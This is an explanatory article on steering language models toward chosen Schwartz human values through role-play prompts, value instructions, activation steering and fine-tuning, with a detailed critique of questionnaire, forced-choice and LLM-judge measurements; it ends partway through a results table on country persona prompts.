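# Making language models express a chosen human value: role-play prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning compared

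## What does it mean for a language model to express a human value?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People ask these models for advice as well as facts, and advice rarely has a single right answer because it depends on what the adviser considers important. Researchers have developed several ways to make a model's answers favour a value chosen in advance, such as tradition, benevolence or personal success.

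Suppose a user's employer has offered her a two-week project abroad that could lead to a promotion, but the dates clash with the holiday her family has always spent together. She asks a language model whether she should skip the holiday. The model could give either of two sensible answers based on the same facts. An answer favouring tradition advises her to stay, because her absence would break a family custom and other projects will come. An answer favouring achievement advises her to go, because chances to prove herself to senior people are rare and the family will meet again next year.

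The recommendation alone does not identify the value, though. "Stay, because your grandmother is ill and wants to see you" is also advice to stay home, but the reason is care for a particular person, which psychologists would class as benevolence. "Stay, because your mother would be upset" is closer to conformity. Value expression is the degree to which a model's output favours or reflects a given human value, and it depends on the reasons in an answer as well as the recommendation. The target value is the one the user or experimenter wants the output to express.

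### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the experiments take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Values are therefore broader than attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or objects. For example, caring about keeping up family customs is a value, but wanting to attend this year's dinner is too specific to be one. Schwartz (2022) adds that people rank their values and that almost any action bears on several of them, so the trade-off among them guides behaviour.

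Schwartz derives the values from three things every human group has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of the group. He therefore expects people in all cultures to recognise them. The original theory has ten basic values in four higher-order groups, and the 2012 revision splits most of the ten into narrower values.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined list |
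|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
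| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Societal; personal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Openness to change (bordering self-enhancement) | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
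| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |

Two more values, humility and face (maintaining one's public image), lie on the borders between groups and bring the refined list to 19. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) groups 54 specific values into 20 categories adapted from Schwartz's, and uses these categories to label the values behind 9,324 written arguments.

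Schwartz treats values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, which researchers may divide as finely as their purpose requires, so none of these numbers is a count of how many values exist. How researchers divide the continuum matters when comparing studies. Schwartz and colleagues cite survey work in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted seeing immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not. An experiment that steers a model toward "security" therefore has a different target from one that steers it toward "societal security".

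The continuum forms a circle, with values whose goals are compatible next to each other and values whose goals conflict far apart. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The layout is based on how a single act can serve some values while working against others. For example, defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but works against conformity. Schwartz notes that people do pursue conflicting values, but at different times and in different settings, "not in a single act".

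This is why raising one value in a model's output should lower its opposite. A reply that recommends one course of action is similar to a single act, and a reply that supports independence tends to oppose obedience. A reply can avoid the conflict by praising both sides, so experimenters sometimes forbid that. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their models to take a clear side on every dilemma in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026).

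Tradition and achievement conflict in the holiday question, but they belong to neighboring groups on the circle, not opposite ones. The circle therefore gives little reason to expect that a model pushed toward tradition will neglect achievement in general. It gives more reason to expect a fall in self-direction, stimulation or hedonism. Even there, Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite may not be the one in sharpest conflict. The circle also describes people, so whether a model's output follows it needs to be tested.

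### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Psychologists measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes what matters to a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). For example, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" is an item for conformity. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the PVQ measures values indirectly because people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them in someone else.

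The version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire for Schwartz's refined theory has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Older versions with 21 and 40 items cover only the original ten values. The 19 values are hard to measure separately even in people. The 57-item version distinguished all of them in 65% of the 90 samples Schwartz examined.

To score the questionnaire, a researcher averages the three answers for each value and then usually subtracts the respondent's average over all items. This centring turns absolute ratings into priorities, since some people rate everything high. It also changes the scores of values whose answers stayed the same, which matters when the respondent is a model. If a prompt raises the raw tradition score by one point and changes no other answers, the overall average rises by 1/19, so the centred tradition score rises by about 0.95 and each of the other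 18 values drops by about 0.05. Centring alone can therefore produce a small, equal drop in the other values. The circle implies an uneven drop, with losses among the values opposite tradition and few or none among its neighbours.

Researchers use the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) both to test models and to choose which values a model should express. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave it to models and found that, under plain instructions, the answers did not show the correlations between values that human answers show. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took questionnaires that 959 Americans had filled in and used each person's scores to decide which values a model should favour when advising that person.

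### Naming, favouring and holding a value

The statement that a language model expresses a human value can mean three things, which are easily confused. The weakest claim is that the model names the value when asked, for example by marking "very much like me" beside a portrait of someone who keeps family customs. A stronger claim is that its answers favour the value, for example by advising the user to stay for the holiday and giving the custom as the reason. The strongest claim is that the model holds the value.

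A reply can name a value without favouring it. For example, it can speak warmly of tradition and then tell the user to book the flight. To guard against this, Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed their LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to give no credit for merely mentioning a value and to rate only the recommendation, the trade-offs and the reasoning. They also told the models giving the advice not to use the value names.

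Holding a value is different from expressing one. Schwartz describes human values as beliefs tied to feeling and as desirable goals that motivate action. A program trained to predict human writing could give the same questionnaire answers and the same advice with or without anything that fits that description, so neither can show whether it holds a value. It is also unclear what would hold the value. Rozen and colleagues recount how early studies treated a model as one individual whose values a researcher could measure, until Kovač and colleagues showed in 2023 that the values in ChatGPT's answers depended heavily on context. Here, "value expression" covers only naming and favouring, which are what the experiments test.

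### What there is to change in a model

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in most of the models discussed here, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update *u* from the token's current vector *x* and the vectors of earlier tokens, and outputs *x* + *u*. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

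Every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, so an experimenter can add another vector to it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this vector space. If tradition has such a direction, adding a vector that points in that direction should make the model's text express tradition more strongly.

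Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that give the strength of each connection in its layers. A developer first trains the model to predict a very large body of text. The developer then trains it further on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning, and usually also on people's preferences between replies. After training, a developer or customer can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the conversation.

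Training leaves a model with default tendencies, which appear when nobody has mentioned a value. In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test cases, a user has won a six-month funded residency to make a series about street vendors, but she delivers medication to elderly neighbours and helps with her sister's newborn twins. With no information about her values, the model advised her to stay at home. Adding her age, gender, ethnicity and politics did not change the advice. Her questionnaire answers placed achievement and self-direction near the top of her values, and every method that used those priorities led the model to recommend the residency.

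Their wider tests showed the same tilt. Given no personal information about users, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave advice whose values correlated weakly (0.18) with the priorities of users who put tradition first and not at all (−0.04) with those of users who put dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training for cautious, prosocial answers is the cause. Han and colleagues call value expression without a value-specific prompt "intrinsic" and ask whether it uses the same internal mechanisms as prompted expression.

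### Three methods, and two kinds of prompt

Prompting means asking the model in words, usually in the system prompt, to express a value, without changing the model itself. It only requires sending the model text, so it works even on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Activation steering multiplies a fixed vector by a number that sets the steering strength, then adds the result to the residual stream while the model writes. The experimenter must be able to change the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), which in practice requires running an open-weight model.

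Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that favour the target value, which builds the tendency into its weights. This requires access to the weights, either to change them or to add a small set of new ones, and all the work is done before the model answers its first prompt.

How much access researchers have to a model limits which methods they can compare on it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran all three methods on two open models, but only prompting on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

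"Prompting" covers two kinds of request. A role-play prompt tells the model to answer as a person or character with stated traits, values or demographics. Rozen and colleagues used the prompt "Answer as a person that is [value]", with phrases such as "obeying all rules and laws" in place of "[value]", and compared it with prompts that supplied a name, a short biography, or an age, gender, job and hobby. A value instruction names a value and asks the model to favour it, without giving it a person or character to play. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system prompt, for example, lists what the user cares about and asks the model to give advice consistent with that.

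Many papers don't distinguish between the two, and the boundary is sometimes hard to draw. Han and colleagues built 500 system prompts from five templates in earlier studies, picked one at random for each query, and analysed all the results as a single "prompted" condition. The example they print has the heading "Your Profile" and continues "You value Stimulation", which barely describes a character. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a list of the user's demographics to represent persona prompts, although nothing in the list asks the model to play the user.

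The distinction matters because a character brings traits besides the chosen value. A model told to be a devout grandmother may also take on an age, a vocabulary and a set of stereotypes, any of which could raise its tradition score. On the PVQ, the model also has to rate how similar someone is to "you". A role-play prompt defines who that is, whereas a value instruction leaves it undefined.

The right request depends on why someone wants the value expressed. A person seeking advice probably wants an adviser who considers her priorities, not an imitation of herself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 92 sought personal advice. In 23 of those, values from different higher-order groups conflicted. These made up a quarter of the advice requests but only 0.23% of the sample. The researchers expect more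 such conflicts in longer conversations, but did not count them. They also note that advice fitted to a person's values is likely to persuade that person better, whoever is doing the persuading.

Social scientists who simulate a population, by contrast, need the model to play characters, because they want a few hundred distinct respondents, each with answers as consistent with one another as a real person's would be.

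An organisation with a code of conduct needs an induced value to persist through a long conversation, even when a user tells the model to drop it. A hospital or a bank, for example, might want its assistant to put security or conformity to rules first with every customer, including those who argue for an exception.

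## How is value expression measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

To check whether steering has made a model express a value such as tradition more strongly, a researcher can have the model fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) or choose between prewritten actions. She can also let the model answer freely and have another language model score the answers, either one at a time or by comparing each steered answer with an unsteered one. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so anyone who claims that a steering method works needs to name the test.

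### Questionnaires

The PVQ is quick to run, and researchers can compare a model's scores with those of human respondents. However, it measures only what a model rates as important, which may have no effect on its advice. The test is also easy for a prompted model, because a model told to value tradition only has to match that instruction to a portrait of someone who keeps family customs.

The answers also depend on how the researcher words the instructions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 40-item PVQ with five wordings of the instructions. One asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", and another about its reasoning patterns and the principles behind its responses. Across the wordings, the standard deviation of a score was 9.3% of its mean on average, compared with 2.5% when the same models chose between actions. A researcher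 who tests only one wording can't tell how much it affects the score. Translation made little difference, as each model's English and Chinese scores correlated at 0.95 or higher.

### Choosing between actions

In a forced-choice test, the model reads about a situation and picks one of several prewritten actions, each meant to express or reject a particular value. This task resembles giving advice more than a questionnaire does. It also lets researchers check whether a model's stated values predict its choices. Psychologists use the term "value-action gap" for the difference between what people say they value and what they do.

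Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 social topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 settings. They used 56 values from Schwartz's work, including wealth, loyalty and choosing one's own goals. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that fits the value and one that goes against it, giving 14,784 actions in total. In two separate tasks, seven models then stated whether they agreed with the value in that setting and chose between the two actions. The researchers used eight wordings per task, averaged the answers, and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

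GPT-4o was the most consistent model, choosing an action that conflicted with its stated position on a value in 14% of the 7,392 cases. GPT-3.5-turbo was the least consistent, at 19%. In one scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power, then chose to make decisions for the team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to its deadlines. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in words and then chose the action that favoured it. In most of its conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4 instead endorsed a value and then chose the action against it.

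The headline scores from this experiment look much worse than those percentages. Shen and colleagues report an F1 score, which here equals 2*a* / (2*a* + *m*), where *a* is the number of cases where both the statement and the action reject the value, and *m* is the number of conflicts. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average score of the seven models, 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18. The formula leaves out cases where both answers favour the value, and 70–80% of all answers were "agree". Random answering would therefore score only about 0.3, the researchers estimate.

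The conflict rate is easier to interpret. If a model's statements and choices were unrelated, and each rejected the value a quarter of the time, they would conflict in 37.5% of cases. The actual rate is 14–19%, so the models' statements predict their choices, though imperfectly. Flawed test items may also explain some of the conflicts, since 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and accepted 88% as correct.

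Huang and colleagues found a weaker link with a different design. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions per request, one for each of Schwartz's original values. The researchers divided these actions into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option representing a different value. A model's score for a value was the share of all questions in which it chose that value's action. The correlation between these ten scores and the ten PVQ scores was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who took both tests.

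With only ten values to correlate, the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too uncertain to show that people are more consistent than models. Some of the human gap is also noise, since people gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated with its options reordered.

Another result suggests a problem with the options themselves. The ten models' choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment training has given all the models the same values. But the average model's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, which could happen if some options were better advice than others. In one question, a separated mother is upset that her former partner will introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting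 her. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify their agreement about new partners, and another is to remind him of the family traditions they agreed to uphold. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose the meeting. If the tradition options are often this weak, a low tradition score partly reflects how those options were written.

Huang and colleagues used the same questions to compare two ways of giving a model a value. They told four models to choose the action that best fitted a named value and, separately, to answer while impersonating a person who strongly endorsed that value. The models picked the fitting action 88.7% of the time when asked for it directly, where guessing would give 25%, and less often when impersonating someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement.

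A simpler explanation for what Huang and colleagues call "role-play resistance" is that a person who strongly values achievement has other values too, and could reasonably choose another action. Huang and colleagues also report drops of up to 10% on the questions that a model had answered correctly in the first condition. Using only those questions inflates the drop, because it excludes every question on which the role-playing model could have done better.

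### Scoring free text

Models normally answer users in free text, without a list of options to choose from. To score these answers, researchers give an LLM judge a definition of each value and ask how strongly the answer reflects that value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer on all 19 values from 1 to 6, the same scale as the PVQ.

A judge can give a high score for a value's vocabulary even when the value has no influence on the advice. For example, a steering method could raise the tradition score by making a model speak warmly of family customs, even if the model still tells the user to skip a traditional holiday.

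Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule denies credit for merely mentioning a value's name or a close variant, so related words like "heritage" or "ancestors" could still affect the judge's score for tradition. A researcher can test for this by reversing an answer's recommendation and reasons while keeping the rest of its vocabulary. If the tradition score barely falls, the judge is responding mostly to the words.

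Loose definitions cause a similar problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's labels on advice with human annotators' labels and narrowed the definitions where the labels differed. Advice to try something new now counts as stimulation only if excitement or challenge is itself the goal, and advice to reduce stress counts as hedonism only if the goal is enjoyment. Agreement with the annotators then reached a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement may be lower on new kinds of text because the researchers adjusted the definitions to improve it.

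Some experimenters report a win rate instead of using a rating scale. The judge reads a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and picks the one that expresses the target value more. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the steered answer wins, and a tie usually counts as half a win.

A win rate shows how often steered answers beat unsteered ones, but not how much the advice changed. Steered answers could win 90 of 100 comparisons by recommending completely different actions, or by each adding one phrase about family. The win rate also depends on the unsteered model. If its answers already favour benevolence, steering toward benevolence is unlikely to win many comparisons, while even slight steering toward dominance could win almost all of them. A judge may also prefer the longer answer or the one it reads first, so experimenters should present each pair in both orders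 and check the lengths.

### Comparing a whole value profile with an answer

A rating or a win rate may be enough when an experiment targets a single value. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted advice to reflect a user's whole set of priorities, so they compared the user's PVQ scores with the judge's scores for the answer, counting only the values relevant to the question.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the two lists. Suppose four values bear on the question, the user ranks them A, B, C, D, and the answer expresses them in the order B, A, C, D. For each value, let *d* be the user's rank minus the answer's rank. A is first for the user and second in the answer, so *d* = −1. B is second for the user and first in the answer, so *d* = 1. For C and D, *d* = 0. The squared differences add up to 2, and with *n* = 4 values the correlation is

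ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ties are common because the judge gives whole-number ratings. Each tied value gets the average of the ranks that the tied values occupy, and the score is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

An answer that swapped C and D instead of A and B would also score 0.8, even though a mistake at the top of the list is more likely to change the recommendation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore also report top-*k* overlap, which is the number of values in both top-*k* lists divided by the number in at least one of them. For *k* = 1, swapping A and B scores 0 and swapping C and D scores 1.

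*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) points out that rank correlation also works badly on texts that express few values. If one reader finds only a trace of tradition in a post and another finds only a trace of conformity, they both rate 17 of the 19 values at zero, yet the correlation between their ratings is slightly below zero. If neither finds any value, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers have to leave out a case of perfect agreement.

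Spearman's correlation ignores the size of the differences between values, which Jensen-Shannon divergence takes into account. The researcher first converts each list into shares that add up to 1, with *P* for the user and *Q* for the answer. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the divergence is

JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the values. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The invented example below compares two answers with a user whose priorities are 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

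| | A | B | C | D | Spearman | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's priorities | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Answer with A and B swapped | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| Answer that exaggerates A | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.067 |

The two measures rank the answers differently. The first answer gets the order slightly wrong but stays close to the user's proportions, while the second has the right order but is mostly about A. A researcher who reports only one measure could miss the problem that the other reveals. Jensen-Shannon divergence also depends on how the researcher converts scores into shares, because centred PVQ scores can be negative and must first be made non-negative. This makes it risky to compare divergences across studies.

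### How well do judges agree with people?

All of these formulas use the judge's ratings, so they are only as accurate as those ratings. People find this task hard too. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate posts from the social network X for all 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. The raters first completed a short training and passed a test, but they still disagreed widely, with some of the largest disagreements over humility, caring and dependability. For eight of the values, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

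In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave people a simpler task with values from six other systems. For each of 12 values, five people rated the value as absent, weak or strong in each of 30 posts. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had two annotators read each of 1,000 Russian texts and choose its main value from Schwartz's original ten. The study compared the annotators' choices with labels that two language models had already agreed on.

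| Study | Measure | People compared with people | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Spearman correlation (higher is better) | 0.201 | 0.165 for GPT-4o; 0.294 after fine-tuning |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Average error on a three-step scale (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Same label chosen | 62.4% | 78.1% |

The rows use different measures, so results can only be compared within a row. In the second and third rows, the model did better than an individual person, but both tests made that easier. Kolluri and colleagues measured the model's error against the average of five people, which removes much of the disagreement between individuals. In the Russian study, two models had already agreed on every label, so the texts were probably clearer than most.

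The first row matters most for steering experiments, because researchers usually use judges that haven't been fine-tuned for the task. GPT-4o agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another. Its agreement became higher than theirs only after Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 posts about which human raters had largely agreed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh defend their judge by citing earlier findings that LLM labels match the human consensus better than individual annotators match each other. That holds in *Alexandria*, but the result for untuned GPT-4o shows that it can't be assumed for every judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave their own judge definitions and examples but didn't fine-tune it, and its ratings of advice correlated with people's at 0.48. Advice may be easier to read than social media posts because it contains a recommendation and reasons.

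Value labels can still be useful in aggregate when individual labels are unreliable. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label posts in people's own X feeds, then reordered the feeds to favour each person's chosen values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the reordered feed from the original without being told which was which, though they found this harder when the ranking combined more values.

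Steering experiments also average over many answers, often thousands, which mostly cancels out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. For example, if a judge scores any cautious advice as benevolent, it will give a higher benevolence score to every method that makes a model more cautious. A judge might also give unduly high scores to text from related models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used two GPT models as judges, and they give this possible bias as a reason for repeating their prompting tests on Google's Gemini.

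### What a sound test needs

A convincing test has the model write freely about a situation in which values conflict. Without a conflict, one piece of kind and sensible advice can satisfy every value. The conflict also has to be fair, or the score will mostly reflect which side offers better advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their scenarios around pairs of values from different higher-order groups, and kept only those in which LLM validators judged both sides comparably defensible.

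Untargeted values need scores too. If a method meant to increase tradition raises conformity and security just as much, it is promoting conservation in general. If it raises all 19 values, the answers may only have become more emphatic. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge rates every value, but their alignment measures include only the values relevant to each scenario, so these measures would miss side effects on the others.

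A separate quality score is necessary because an answer can express a value strongly while contradicting itself or inventing facts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 whether an answer's reasons support its recommendation, rely on facts in the question and deal with the main trade-off, and told it to ignore which side the answer took. Answers prompted toward personal values such as power and achievement still averaged 3.68, against 3.86 for social values such as benevolence. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o marked down the values rather than the reasoning, since the prompt changed only which values an answer emphasised. Self-interested advice may also have been harder to argue well in those scenarios.

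Human readers can help to tell these explanations apart if they don't know which method produced each answer. Each answer needs several readers because people disagree so much. In Epstein and colleagues' data, two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.2. At that level, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of the reliability of the average rating from *k* readers, which is 0.2*k* / [1 + 0.2(*k* − 1)] on a scale from 0 to 1. Six readers would reach 0.6, and it would take 16 to reach 0.8.

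## What does a role-play prompt achieve?

A role-play prompt never fully describes a person, so the model fills in the rest from what its training text associates with such people. The table gives invented examples for the holiday question and shows what each kind of prompt leaves unspecified.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Character who holds the value | "You are Ruth. You have never missed the family's summer holiday and want your grandchildren to keep it going." | Ruth's other values, her background and her way of speaking |
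| Demographic persona | "Answer as a 71-year-old retired nurse from rural Ohio." | All of her values |
| Plain value instruction | "Give advice that favours tradition." | What tradition requires here and how far to take it |
| Full value profile | "The user scores 5.7 out of 6 on tradition, 5.3 on benevolence, 3.1 on achievement…" | Which scores matter for this question, unless the prompt selects them |
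| Third-person prediction | "How would a 71-year-old retired nurse from rural Ohio answer this question?" | All of her values, but the model doesn't speak as her |

Only character prompts and demographic persona prompts are role-play. Researchers test the other kinds of prompt as alternatives, and the results differ enough that "prompting" is too broad a description of an experiment's method.

### Filling in a questionnaire in character

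The easiest test is to describe a character who holds one value and give the model the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Hyland, Newsham and Prince did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*. They described a character for each of Schwartz's ten original values with three related words, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction. They also described ten characters who reject the values, using words of opposite meaning. The model filled in the 57-item questionnaire 300 times as each character and 300 times as "a neutral individual".

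Every character who held a value scored higher on it than the neutral individual, and every character who rejected a value scored lower. The shifts were very large compared with the variation between runs. For tradition, the *t* statistic was 155, which with 300 runs in each group corresponds to a gap of about 13 standard deviations. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt vary far less than answers from different people, so the gap shows that the shift is reliable but does not imply that the character is far more traditional than a real person.

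The results for security were less clear when compared with human scores. The character who valued security scored below the human median on societal security, and the character who rejected it scored above the median on personal security. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not have fully induced the value, or that GPT by default expresses less concern for security than people do. Raising a value above the model's default therefore doesn't guarantee a high score by human standards.

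The test is also easy, because the descriptive words come largely from the same theory as the questionnaire items. Hyland and colleagues describe the results as simulated behaviour and leave open whether the characters would make different decisions.

Hyland and colleagues also tested the model without a value prompt. When it saw each item in a separate call, its answers to the three items for a value showed no consistency on Cronbach's alpha, a standard test of whether answers to related items rise and fall together. When it saw all 57 items in one prompt, its answers were consistent for 16 of the 19 values. From this, they draw the stronger conclusion that the model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values.

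A simpler explanation is random sampling. Every run used the same instructions, so sampling alone made the answers differ, and it is independent across separate calls. The answers therefore wouldn't correlate, and alpha would be near zero even for a model with perfectly steady values. The high alphas from the single prompt suggest that earlier answers on a sheet influence later ones.

### Do the other values follow?

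If a role-play prompt raises the tradition score and leaves the other 18 values untouched, it hasn't produced a believable person.

Rozen and colleagues tested this on six models, with 300 completed questionnaires for each type of prompt. They calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 questionnaires, then placed the 19 values on a flat map so that values that rise and fall together lie close together. For human respondents, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle. They then rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching values, so a perfect match would score 0.

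| What the prompt adds to the questionnaire instructions | Mismatch with the human map, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| An age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short biography written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| "Answer as a person that is [value]" | 0.10–0.23 |

Each model ran at two temperatures (settings for how much randomness goes into its choice of words). Naming a value gave the best match, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. This is because the models adjusted the other values too, although the prompt mentioned only one. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored slightly lower, and scores fell with distance from it in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

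The comparison favours the value prompt, though. Values can only correlate across respondents if the respondents differ, and the value prompt supplies 19 different values, whereas a new surname may hardly change the answers. At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, 300 questionnaires based on 19 values must include many near-duplicates. The good match is therefore stronger evidence that the models have learned which values go together than that they can simulate 300 separate people.

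Hyland and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini. Characters who valued tradition, conformity or security gave similar answers to one another and to characters who rejected stimulation or self-direction. Telling a model to reject stimulation therefore has much the same effect as telling it to value tradition, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to express tradition alone.

Describing values also seems to work better than describing demographics when the aim is to reproduce survey answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found consistently lower error with value descriptions than with demographic ones. Adding a nationality helped the demographic descriptions a lot but the value descriptions only a little, presumably because the values already gave the model most of the information that a nationality would add.

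### A value instruction in conversation

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested a plain value instruction on free text, using 1,000 everyday dialogues. They had Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual moral guardrails, write the next line of each dialogue. The baseline prompt asked for "a short response", and the test prompt also asked that the response align with a named value. A trained classifier checked for the value in the last part of the original dialogue and again after the model's reply.

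For each value, let *G* be the number of dialogues that gained it, *R* the number that retained it, *L* the number that lost it and *N* the number that never had it. The score is

*S* = *G* + *R* − *L* − 0.5*N*,

which the researchers rescale so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. The penalty for *N* is smaller because some values don't fit some conversations. For self-direction, the baseline prompt gave *G* = 175, *R* = 192, *L* = 118 and *N* = 515, so *S* = −8.5. The lowest possible score was −655 and the highest 1,000, so the rescaled score is 646.5 / 1,655 = 0.39. With the value instruction it rose to 0.85.

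With a role-play prompt, the average score across all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The classifier found the requested value after 55% of baseline replies and 82% of instructed ones. Conformity improved least, from 41% to 51%. Universalism also gained little because its baseline score was already high, although Abbo and Belpaeme list it among the values that benefited most.

These gains were measured with a weak classifier, whose average F1 score was 0.66 out of 1 on labelled test data. For self-direction, the value with the largest gain, it picked the right label out of three only 52% of the time. Its input also included the previous speaker's line, so a "retained" value may have come from that line instead of the reply. And since the instruction names the value, a reply that just repeats the word could count as a success. The result is good evidence that the instruction changed the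 text, but it doesn't show how much the point of view changed.

### Playing a person or predicting one

To learn how people in Jordan would answer a question, a user can tell the model to answer as a Jordanian or ask it to predict a Jordanian's answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that these two requests often aren't equivalent.

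Four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, in a test covering 13 countries and seven languages. The plain prompt contained only the translated question. The other prompts each added a sentence naming a country, such as Jordan: "I am from Jordan" (the user-country prompt), "Answer as if you are from Jordan" (the persona-country prompt) or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" (the third-person prompt).

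The researchers measured how far each answer was from the real answers of people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted this distance from the distance for the model's answer to the plain English question. A positive result means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to those of people in the country, and a negative result means it moved the answer further away.

| Model | Translation only | User-country | Persona-country | Third-person |
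|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

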